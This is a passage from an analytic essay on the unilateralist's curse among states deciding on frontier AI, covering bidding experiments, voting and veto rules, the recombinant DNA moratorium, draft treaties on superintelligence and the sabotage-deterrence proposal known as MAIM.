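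Groups of three discussed each bid by text for two minutes and had to agree unanimously. In the easy version, the share of best bids rose from 30.6% when members decided alone to 51.9% by the end. In the difficult version, it fell from 22.2% to 6.7% when the groups first began to decide together, and recovered only to 17.5%. When members disagreed, the group usually chose the median proposal, even if one member had found the best answer. Deciding together therefore helped when most members could solve the problem alone, but when only one could, the others usually overruled that member. The samples were small, with only ten groups in the difficult version, but a cabinet with one good game theorist might overrule that person in the same way.

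### Neglecting what others know

Holt and Sherman's 1994 experiment rules out the explanation that people like to bid high. They varied the range of company values so that a buyer who ignored what the seller's acceptance implies about the company's worth would bid too much in one design, too little in another and the right amount in a third. Cohen and Li re-analysed the results in *Cursed Rationalizability* (September 2026).

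| Design | Best bid | Bid that neglects the meaning of acceptance | What buyers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's curse | 3.00 | 3.56 | Bid even more than 3.56 |
| Loser's curse | 1.00 | 0.81 | Bid even less than 0.81 |
| No curse | 2.00 | 2.00 | Bid close to 2.00 |

Economists call such a player "cursed". A cursed player knows how often others act and how likely each situation is, but ignores the connection between the two. Older theories also assumed that players correctly predict one another's behaviour, which is odd for people who keep making a harmful mistake. Cohen and Li drop that assumption and still predict the direction of the errors. Their result makes the neglect more plausible in first encounters, where nobody has had time to learn what the others usually do, and decisions about new AI capabilities are often first encounters.

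Experience only slowly reduces bidders' neglect of what winning implies. In a two-bidder auction that Cohen and Li also re-analyse, each bidder saw one of two numbers between 1 and 4, and the prize was their sum. A bidder who saw 1.5 should have assumed that the other number was no higher and bid 3. A bidder who ignored what winning implied would have bid 4. The fitted formulas give bids of about 4.3 for beginners who saw 1.5 and about 4.0 for experienced bidders.

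Changing how a choice is presented may help more. Cohen and Li describe an experiment by Charness and Levin in which people still overbid when a card replaced the seller, so misunderstanding other people was not the only cause. Most of the overbidding disappeared when a simplified version laid out the choice as a set of lotteries. A government could similarly require its advisers to write down what they would believe if every other capable state had examined the step and refused to take it.

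### From bidders to governments

The experiments show that people commonly neglect what others' choices reveal, and that intelligence, money and feedback do not reliably correct this. Managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students. Dyer, Kagel and Levin suspected that the managers' rules of thumb worked only in their own trade, and expected the curse to be strongest in new markets and among participants who come and go. By that reasoning, governments new to frontier AI should be especially prone to it.

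The size of the effect is much harder to transfer to governments. Bidders in the laboratory knew how noisy their signals were and how many rivals they had, and governments know neither. But governments have months, expert staff and, unlike the student bidders, access to advice from people who know about the curse. Real firms may also do better than laboratory bidders. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues that found impressively rational bidding in federal auctions. But those firms can learn from repeated sales, which a state that releases a dangerous model cannot do.

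The experiments by Lewis and colleagues come closer to the model because the participants shared a goal instead of bidding for their own profit, but these participants also acted too often.

Counting rivals is also difficult. In early American offshore oil sales, winners lost money on average where seven or more companies bid. Kagel notes that the companies may still have reasoned correctly, because most tracts attracted fewer than six bids and the companies could not know which tracts would draw more. A government that discounts its optimism for one rival when six could act will likewise be too bold.

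### Reading another state's restraint

In an example from Cohen and Li, a well-informed partner joins a venture in good conditions, which occur three quarters of the time, and stays out in bad ones. A player who enters alongside the partner gains 1, and one who enters alone in bad conditions loses 5. A player who understands that the partner's absence means bad conditions expects to lose 0.5 by entering, and so stays out. A cursed player also expects the partner to be absent a quarter of the time but does not link this to bad conditions. This player expects to lose only 2 on average when entering alone, and enters because the overall expected gain is 0.25.

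The partner's absence is informative because the partner could have joined and would have done so in good conditions. Most states have never trained a frontier AI model because they lack the chips, so their inaction is almost no evidence about V*. If a state thinks there is an even chance that the only other state was unable to act, its threshold should fall from 0.54 to 0.21, according to an original calculation with the same prior and errors.

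American officials could read China's absence from the very largest training runs as caution, but a shortage of advanced chips explains it at least as well. Bostrom and colleagues note, however, that some actors may lack the means only because they once judged the step to be bad and stopped preparing for it, so their inability to act would reflect an earlier refusal. This seems a minor factor in AI, where cost alone excludes most countries, but it could matter for a rich state that had decided against a national programme.

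Rivalry makes restraint by capable states harder to interpret. A government may hold back to avoid provoking a competitor, or call for a pause because it is losing. Trump claimed that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind, an interpretation that is convenient for a government that does not want to slow down. Restraint is better evidence of danger when a state gives up a military or commercial lead it could have gained, because its estimate of the harm is then probably high.

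The hydrogen bomb case shows how hard it can be to judge how much weight others' refusals deserve. Four governments had kept the design secret, and a magazine following the model would have counted four refusals. But the staff of *The Progressive* thought secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. If they were right about the motive, the governments' silence was weaker evidence that publication would harm the world. It was still some evidence, since keeping the bomb from more countries served the common good as well as the governments' own interests.

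A state that appears to be holding back may also be working in secret, since satellite images do not show what a data centre is computing. In the simplest model this possibility does not affect another state's decision, because if its rival has already taken the step, nothing it does can change the outcome. That is roughly true when a state is deciding whether to publish weights that a rival is about to publish anyway. The reasoning fails in a race to deploy, where a second system adds its own risk and fear of a hidden programme gives states a reason to hurry.

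A rival's activity is just as ambiguous. A state may build because it believes the system is safe, or because it expects its competitor to build first, even though it shares everyone's fears. Treating its programme as evidence of confidence in the technology could repeat the bidders' error in reverse, by inferring a judgment of V* from a choice that had another cause.

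## Deference rules among states

A state that discounts its own optimism has to guess what other states believe, and it is often hard to tell why they are holding back. A deference rule removes the guesswork by giving the decision to a group, an institution or a named decider. Bostrom and colleagues describe this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". A government that follows such a rule can still believe a step would benefit the world and argue for it in public, but it does not take the step unless the decider approves.

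Deference requires simpler reasoning than discounting because officials do not have to share a prior with their rivals or work out a conditional estimate. However, officials need more self-restraint to defer, since they may have to give up something they still think is good.

### How the rules compare

The simplest rule is to follow existing institutions, such as laws or customs, when the curse would disappear if everyone obeyed them. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a group of scientific journals. After two published studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, the journals agreed to screen papers for material that could be misused and to seek outside advice before publishing it. The procedure had no legal force but may still have helped. Rules like this already have some support, but the institution may be biased, and no institution exists for many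 international questions.

Where no institution exists to defer to, the actors able to take the step can hold a majority vote and follow the result. If they cannot organise a vote, each can act only if it judges that a majority would approve. They can also let one named actor decide for everyone. In Bostrom and colleagues' deliberately odd example, the tallest person able to take the step decides. This rule removes the curse, but it does not protect against the tallest person's own mistakes, and hardly anyone would accept it.

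The table compares these rules for the earlier example of five actors with independent errors, using original calculations from the founding paper's model. The last column again assumes that the true values of steps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so perfect knowledge would yield an average gain of 0.40 per step.

| Rule | Harmful step taken (V* = −1) | Good step taken (V* = +1) | Average gain per step |
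|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 57.8% | 99.99% | 0.21 |
| Each acts if it expects a majority to approve | 25.0% | 97.6% | 0.27 |
| One named actor decides | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.28 |
| A majority vote decides | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0.35 |

A named decider takes the harmful step as often as any lone actor would, with probability p = 0.159. A majority approves it only if at least three of the five misjudge it at once. The chance of this is

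10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 3.1%

If the five states shared all their evidence and acted on the average estimate, they would gain 0.36 per step, barely more than by voting. This matters for governments with secrets to protect, because a vote requires each to reveal only a yes or a no.

The second row assumes that each actor wrongly predicts the majority's verdict 5% of the time, independently of the others. Even this small error rate makes the harmful step much more likely, because one wrong prediction is enough for the step to go ahead. Under the rule, the curse arises from errors in estimating other actors' opinions rather than errors in estimating V*. If the actors are wrong 10% of the time, the chance of the harmful step rises to 42.8%. If each assumes that the others agree with it, the rule changes nothing. Bostrom and colleagues expect the rule to help somewhat even when predictions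 are poor, provided that the most optimistic actors know they are unusually optimistic.

Voting also loses much of its advantage when the actors' errors are correlated. If they share half the variance of their errors, a majority takes the harmful step about 11% of the time, while a single designated decider still takes it 15.9% of the time.

States have the most reason to agree to a vote before they have studied the step. At that point, each of the five expects to gain 0.35 per step with a vote and 0.21 without one. A state that already values the step more highly than the others do will see the vote as an obstacle to a good step. For frontier AI, this period may be partly over, since several governments have taken public positions.

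### Who should vote

Bostrom and colleagues' voting rules include only actors able to take the step. These actors are often easy to identify, but Bostrom and colleagues see reasons to include others. Other people may be just as competent to judge. It also seems morally wrong for a vote among three capable actors to settle the matter if two of them approve the step but it will affect millions of people, nearly all of whom object. A vote among capable actors may also favour the step because some of the doubters never developed the means to take it.

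Very few states can build the most advanced AI systems. If only the United States and China can, a majority vote requires both to agree. Nearly everyone who would bear the harm has no vote. The two states may also gain from building or deploying a system at others' expense, and voting does not correct for that.

In an extension of the five-actor example, each of the five capable states would gain 1.5 from a step that harms the world by 1. A vote among them approves the step 82.5% of the time. If ten states with no private gain also vote, the chance of approval falls to 5.7%, or to 29.3% if the ten make errors twice as large. Outsiders can therefore improve the vote without being great experts, as long as they judge independently and care about the harm.

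But outsiders can have private interests too, such as holding back a leading rival. One vote per state would also give tiny countries the same weight as India. Weitzman's proposed assembly on geoengineering avoids this problem by weighting votes by population. A compromise would be to admit only states that can test advanced models themselves, but this would exclude most of the people at risk.

Bostrom and colleagues also give a reason to exclude some nations from voting. Suppose five nations can each start a geoengineering project. Four agree to obey a majority vote, and the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Letting the fifth vote seems unfair, because it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any freedom. Excluding it might also encourage nations to commit to obeying the vote.

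In the numerical example, the fifth nation refuses to be bound by the vote, and excluding it from voting does not change the risk. If it thinks the step is good, it acts anyway. If it does not, at least three of the other four must approve, whether or not it votes. The chance of the harmful step therefore stays at 17.0%, and the argument for exclusion has to rest on fairness and incentives. The other four still cut the risk from 57.8% to 17.0% by obeying the vote. That is reasonably good news for a partial agreement on AI, but it assumes that the nation outside has no special reason to act.

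### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The best-known case of voluntary deference in the founding paper is a moratorium on research into recombinant DNA, DNA that combines genetic material from different sources. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop this research until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues write that the moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on the conditions under which the research should continue.

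The scientists decided by consensus instead of voting. Presumably some of them thought their own experiments were safe but waited anyway, as a deference rule requires. Waiting was a fairly small sacrifice, because the pause lasted less than a year and those who observed it lost only some months of work. The pause also had a clear end, and its conditions were set by members of the same profession as those who had to wait.

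Frontier AI research also depends on few people. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote a draft treaty in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. A much smaller group, probably numbering in the hundreds, is critical to frontier work. A group of that size could meet and agree on a pause. But these people work for competing companies in rival countries, and an employer or government that disliked the agreement could look for replacements. The moratorium shows that experts can defer to one another when little is at stake between them, but it is weaker evidence that governments would do so when they fear losing a military lead.

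### The duty to notify and consult

International law already has a model procedure for projects that could harm other countries. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that develops and codifies international law, set it out in *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of draft articles with commentary. The articles cover lawful activities that risk significant harm abroad, including those with a small chance of disaster.

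The final text, *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law), requires a state's prior approval for any such activity on its territory, and the state must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. If the assessment shows a significant risk, the state must notify the countries likely to be affected, share the relevant technical information and wait up to six months for their response before deciding. Any of the countries can then ask for consultations to seek a fair balance of their interests. Relevant factors include the size of the risk, the benefits of the activity and whether the affected countries would help pay for prevention.

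If consultation fails, the state may proceed, but it must still take the other countries' interests into account, and they keep any other legal rights. The Commission explains that forbidding the state to proceed would in effect give the affected countries a veto. It cites the Lake Lanoux arbitration, in which the tribunal warned that an affected country might paralyse negotiations in bad faith.

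These articles are not a deference rule in the full sense, because the most optimistic state still makes the final decision. They are useful because they require that state to hear other estimates first. If that persuaded five states to act on their average estimate, the chance of a harmful step in the example would fall from 57.8% to 1.3%. The chance would stay at 57.8% if the most optimistic state heard the other estimates but did not change its decision.

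The duty to notify also depends on the state's own risk assessment, so a state that wrongly thinks an AI system is safe may conclude that it has nothing to report. Other countries can challenge that conclusion by documenting their reasons for concern. The state must then explain its conclusion, consult them if they are not satisfied and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. If a dispute lasts more than six months and the countries cannot agree on how to settle it, any of them can demand a fact-finding commission, but the countries only have to consider its report in good faith.

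The procedure fits frontier AI poorly in other ways. It covers only harm through "physical consequences", which might include an attack on a power grid but probably not mass unemployment. States may withhold information vital to national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, which could include most of what rivals would want to know about a new model. The full six-month wait could also use up most of the lead that American models have over Chinese ones, which Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes is about seven months.

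The articles also lack the force of a treaty. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), written by the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on the topic, reports that the UN General Assembly "took note" of them. The Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) listed no treaty based on them as of July 2015. Some of the duties have a basis in older law, and the commentary traces the general duty to prevent harm abroad to court decisions and earlier declarations. But a state that skipped the six-month wait for an AI system would probably not break any binding rule by that alone.

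### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

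The signatories disagree about what they signed. One, writing in Asia Times, called it a demand for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause requested in a 2023 open letter. The computer scientist Stuart Russell considers it a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban or moratorium in the usual sense, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Both readings fit the text because the ban is conditional, and its strictness depends on the conditions.

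The two conditions, scientific agreement and public acceptance, correspond to the wider electorates that Bostrom and colleagues discuss. Scientists would judge the facts, and the public would decide whether to accept the result, since they would live with it. A government that thought superintelligence was safe would have to wait until both groups agreed.

The statement does not specify who determines that a consensus exists, how broad it must be or which public has to approve. The institute supported the call with an American poll in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it would be safe and controllable. The poll did not measure what people in China or India want. If "broad consensus" meant agreement among at least four of five independent judges, the group in the earlier example would approve a harmful step 0.3% of the time but reject a good one 18% of the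 time, and a stricter standard would block more good steps.

Finke examines what would happen if states made expert consensus a formal condition for ending limits on AI. They might appoint a council and ask it how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the limits. Finke expects governments to resist this. They may weigh unemployment against extinction differently, or be collectively more or less cautious than the council, and would then feel they had lost some sovereignty.

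A narrower question, such as whether an AI system has passed a particular safety test, might be easier to accept. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have been proved wrong within a week. Finke also expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, so a condition based on consensus would probably keep the prohibition in place for some time.

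The statement is a public appeal and does not bind states that disagree with it. No treaty, inspectors or penalties back it, so it works only if governments adopt its conditions as law or voters punish them for refusing.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher and Abecassis's group wants governments to adopt a much more specific proposal, a treaty whose full text it published in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented a shorter version in 2026 at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The group believes superintelligence built with anything like current methods could kill everyone, and it wants to postpone it for as long as safety research needs, potentially for decades.

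The treaty would limit AI training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Parties would ban new runs above 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the estimated 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they would make dangerous systems possible with less computing power.

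An Executive Council would hold most of the power. Its first members would be the United States and China, and its decisions would require both to agree. A technical body could change the training limits, and in an emergency its director could do so immediately, but such a change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. Other countries could join discussions if the council invited them, and could recommend amendments, which the council would not have to adopt.

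This council is close to the narrowest electorate that Bostrom and colleagues considered, a vote among the actors able to take the step. Scher and colleagues argue that its membership reflects who holds power and that a small council can decide quickly. They expect it to grow but leave its membership to negotiation. Countries that bear the risk but cannot build frontier systems would gain protection from both powers' mistakes, without an equal say in when the restrictions end.

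The standard for ending the halt is less precise than the limits on training. Possible conditions include a field of safety research that has solved relevant problems reliably for years, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. In practice, the two council members would have to agree that the conditions had been met.

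A party that disagrees could withdraw with twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. It would first have to help the others confirm that it could not build or deploy dangerous AI systems after leaving. If the council found that a party had broken the treaty, it could call for sanctions, recommend "protective actions" or demand that the party give up hardware. Protective actions include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware.

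These measures bind smaller states much more firmly than the two leading powers, the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself. A separate provision would restrain them by allowing any party to take protective action on credible evidence of a violation, with the council reviewing it afterwards. But a strike on American or Chinese data centres could start a war between nuclear powers, so the threat may not be very believable.

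The treaty would also permit protective action against countries that never joined. Their governments would be coerced by states with a different estimate of V*, rather than deferring to anyone, and one state acting alone could wrongly judge that an attack was justified. The draft tries to limit this danger by requiring the attacker to act proportionately and explain its action publicly.

### The state with the least reason to defer

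Under any deference rule, the state that most needs to hold back is the one that expects the most benefit from the step, for the world or for itself, so by its own estimate it loses the most by obeying. In the five-state example, suppose four states obey a majority vote and the fifth refuses because it expects a private gain of 1.5. The harmful step then happens 69.6% of the time, compared with 84.5% if all five decide alone, so restraint by four states achieves fairly little when the fifth has a strong interest in acting.

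The United States most likely has the most to give up in a mutual halt on AI. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposed treaty, and they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. China has less to give up.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet, since as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. Their main reply is that leaders who understood the danger would change their minds, because no government would knowingly accept even a 10% chance of human extinction.

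Nuclear history gives some support to the idea that states may accept outside oversight when they fear catastrophe. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at one in three or higher. Governments with such fears later allowed international inspectors into their nuclear facilities, an unprecedented concession.

But this reply concerns a state that has become convinced of the danger, and such a state does not have to defer against its own judgment. The treaty would still help it by letting it check that its rival had stopped too, as a state in Tan's race or Roussel and colleagues' Trust world needs to do. The treaty would do much less to restrain a government that remained sincerely optimistic.

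Scher and colleagues also propose rewards and penalties. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that refused could face sanctions. These incentives could work on most countries, especially if the two largest AI powers applied them together. They would have much less effect on those two powers, since no coalition of other countries would be strong enough to sanction both.

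Finke proposes reducing what states give up by deferring. The limits on training would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. The member states would have to accept these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A state could leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

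A government would find this easier to sign than a halt that might last decades, but an easy exit is most useful to the state that most needs restraining. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, under a clause that also required extraordinary events. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and hostile states. Finke accepts the risk because a state with no legal way out may break the agreement. Finke expects that, without shared technical controls over one another's chips, great powers will refrain from cheating mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters more if they still gain from trade with one another, and they may not once one of them has much more advanced AI.

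Scher and colleagues also suggest building up to the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. States could take these steps without first agreeing to stop, and each would give them some practice in accepting limits. The channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 resembles such a first step. But four days later President Trump promised never to stifle AI, so his government probably does not see the channel as the beginning of a halt.

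## When one state can block: vetoes, sabotage and too much caution

The council in the draft treaty decides by consensus, so either the United States or China can stop a change to its rules. This prevents one overly optimistic state from changing the rules alone, but it leaves the decision to the more pessimistic of the two. An actor that can block a step alone is called a spoiler. A group with spoilers misses good steps for the same reason that a group whose members can each act alone takes harmful ones, which is that the member with the most extreme judgment decides.

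Bostrom and colleagues use a Norse myth to illustrate how one party can block an action that everyone else supports. The goddess of the underworld agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr stayed in the underworld. They call such cases "formally equivalent" to the original curse, except that the action tends to happen too rarely instead of too often.

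In the five-actor example with V* = +1, each actor has a 15.9% chance of wrongly thinking the step harmful. All five approve it only if none of them makes this mistake, which has a probability of 0.841⁵, or 42.2%. A unanimity rule therefore blocks the good step 57.8% of the time, exactly as often as five actors who can each act alone take a harmful step with V* = −1. A majority vote, as before, approves the good step 96.9% of the time. These figures and those in the table are original calculations from the founding paper's model.

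| Approvals needed from five states | Good step approved (V* = +1) | Harmful step approved (V* = −1) | Average gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.99% | 57.8% | 0.21 |
| Two | 99.7% | 18.1% | 0.32 |
| Three | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0.35 |
| Four | 81.9% | 0.3% | 0.32 |
| Five | 42.2% | 0.01% | 0.21 |

If good and harmful steps are equally common and equally large, giving everyone a veto is no better on average than letting anyone act. The case for a stricter rule depends on harmful steps doing more damage than good steps do good. If the chances of error stay fixed, requiring four approvals instead of three is better once a harmful step does about five times as much damage as a good step does good. Requiring all five is better only when that ratio exceeds about 150. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone may well accept a ratio that high, but it is hard to justify for most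 other decisions about AI.

### The Security Council

Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto any non-procedural resolution. Bostrom and colleagues note that the Soviet Union often used its veto in the UN's early years to keep new members out. More recently, the United States has vetoed resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have vetoed resolutions on the war in Syria.

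Some of these vetoes presumably reflect national interests, and others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. Outsiders struggle to tell them apart because governments defend both in the same terms. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a draft resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks.

A private loss makes a state more likely to veto a step, just as a private gain makes it more likely to act. If each of five states would lose 0.5 from a step that benefits the world by 1, the chance that at least one of them blocks it rises from 57.8% to 84.2%. A state that would lose 1.5 has a 69% chance of blocking it, and would always block it if the evidence were perfect. The Council's record therefore shows that one member can stop the rest, but not how often that member was mistaken.

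### Voters who reason about being decisive

A state with a veto can correct for its pessimism much as a state that can act alone corrects for its optimism. Its veto changes the outcome only if every other state approves, and in that case its estimate is the lowest and probably too low. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, each of four states should veto a step only if it estimates the step's value to be below −1. This rule cuts the chance that they block a good step from 49.9% to 8.8% but raises the chance that they approve a harmful one from 0.06% to 6.2%.

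Political scientists call this reasoning strategic voting and have studied it mainly in juries. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) challenged the common belief that requiring a unanimous verdict protects innocent defendants but acquits more guilty ones. Suppose a juror privately thinks the defendant is innocent. A vote to acquit changes the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict, and if they do, they have probably seen signs of guilt. The juror may sensibly conclude that the private impression is misleading and vote to convict. But the other jurors may have reasoned the same way, in which case their votes are weaker evidence of guilt than they seem.

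Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that requiring a unanimous verdict can produce a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person may rise as the jury grows.

The same reasoning applies to five states that must all approve a step. Suppose good and harmful steps are equally likely, both errors are equally costly, and each state has a good or bad impression that is right 80% of the time. A state with a good impression approves. Let s be the chance that a state with a bad impression approves anyway. Each state then approves a good step with probability a = 0.8 + 0.2s and a harmful one with probability b = 0.2 + 0.8s. A bad impression makes harm four times as likely as benefit, while approval by the other four makes benefit (a/b)⁴ times as likely as harm. These cancel out when

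(a/b)⁴ = 4

which gives s = 0.56. If all five states follow this strategy, none can improve the result by changing its own vote. The table gives the error rates, again from original calculations.

| Rule for five states | Good step blocked | Harmful step approved |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, each follows its own impression | 67.2% | 0.03% |
| Unanimity, each reasons about being decisive | 37.2% | 11.1% |
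| Majority, each follows its own impression | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Unanimity works better on average when states vote strategically than when each follows its own impression. But strategic voting removes most of the protection against harmful steps, which was the reason for requiring unanimity. A majority vote does better both on average and at preventing harmful steps. With twenty states under unanimity, strategic voters block the good step about 37% of the time and approve the harmful one 14.6% of the time.

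Laboratory evidence supports part of this. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people made jury-like decisions under majority or unanimity rules, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, a large share of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. Individual votes fit the game theory well, but the groups' decisions departed from it.

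Real negotiators can also talk before they vote and try again if they fail. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication and mistrials to the earlier models and defends the traditional view of unanimity. Models with mistrials match diplomacy more closely, since a failed treaty vote usually leads to another round of talks. However, Feddersen comments in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. If governments' private interests differ, they have an additional reason to conceal what they believe, because a government with a veto can demand concessions for its consent.

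### A treaty that any state can hold up

Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that enter into force only when every signatory has ratified them. If twenty states had to ratify an AI treaty worth +1 to the world, at least one would refuse 96.8% of the time, even if none had a selfish reason. If only fifteen of the twenty had to ratify it, the treaty would enter into force 91.6% of the time. The lower requirement would help less if the United States and China refused, because a halt that bound neither of them would leave frontier development almost untouched.

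A unanimity rule also favours whatever happens when states fail to agree. Before a treaty exists, states are free to build, so one government that is too optimistic about AI can prevent a worthwhile halt. Once a halt is in force, one government that is too pessimistic can prolong it after the danger has passed. If two states decide, their errors are independent and the change would be worth +1, the chance of each mistake is 29.2%.

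The exit clause in the draft treaty and the expiry date in Finke's proposal are partly remedies for this second mistake. But they shift the advantage back to the state that wants to build, which brings back the risk of the original curse. No default protects against both errors, so the choice should depend on which error is worse.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state may also be able to block a rival without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance before it can succeed. The paper compares MAIM to nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

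Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a superintelligence project threatens rivals because its owner may be able to dominate everyone else if it succeeds, and everyone is in danger if the owner loses control of it. A rival would therefore have reason to sabotage it covertly, then to use open cyberattacks, then to attack its data centres physically, and finally to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Knowing this, states would avoid starting such projects. Hendrycks and colleagues say the impulse to sabotage already exists, and they suggest that governments make it less dangerous by agreeing on the order of escalation, placing data centres far from cities and giving rivals more information about what happens inside them.

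In the model, a rival that sabotages any project it thinks harmful acts like the regulator whose approval a company needed in the earlier example. If sabotage always works, a step with V* = −1 again goes ahead 2.5% of the time, while a step with V* = +1 goes ahead 70.8% of the time instead of 84.1%. That trade-off is worthwhile if the attacks have no other downsides. With four possible saboteurs, however, there is about a 50% chance that at least one would attack a project with V* = +1.

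One state can also attack an AI project alone, and the attack may harm everyone, for instance by starting a war. The state most pessimistic about the project may also be the most optimistic about attacking it. MAIM could therefore replace one unilateralist situation with another.

### Whose estimate triggers an attack

Each rival decides for itself when a project has become too dangerous, without a council or vote. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that projects are disrupted "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats". The rival judges the threat to its own survival, not the project's value to the world. A system that would benefit most people but leave Russia permanently weaker could provoke a Russian attack. Better evidence of these effects would then make an attack more likely, as it makes a veto more likely from a state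 that would suffer a large private loss.

The rival must also judge the project from a distance. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would rely too much on tracking chips, computing power and data centres, and could miss advances in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason. Progress may also come in sudden jumps, and the United States alone has at least a dozen frontier developers to watch. Spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to steal its secrets, and a state that fears sabotage has reason to spread false information about its progress.

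In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Missing a real breakthrough seems far worse to a state than a false alarm, so a frightened government may attack on weak evidence. Its rival knows this and may attack first.

Poor observation widens the spread of estimates, which in the model makes both harmful steps and attacks on good projects more likely. A government that attacks on mere suspicion sets its threshold above zero, which makes false alarms even more common.

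*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives reasons to doubt that states could say in advance what they would attack. Deterrence needs a red line that both sides understand and the deterring side can monitor. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the red line, but developers can approach that in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. A rival may have very little time left once it detects the last step. States could demand inspections under threat of sabotage, but this is circular if they need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

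MIRI also argues that sabotage would probably delay a project rather than stop it. A developer whose training run is corrupted can return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other and carried on more slowly. The threat of delay may not deter a government that expects the winner to dominate the world, so its rival may have to threaten something worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

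Other critics question whether the threat of sabotage gives a state any reason to stop. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argues that a state is about as badly off halting its programme as having it sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either side could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Wildeford's essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also questions the nuclear comparison. Hendrycks and Khoja report two of its objections: retaliation would be less reliable, and victims might not know who had attacked them.

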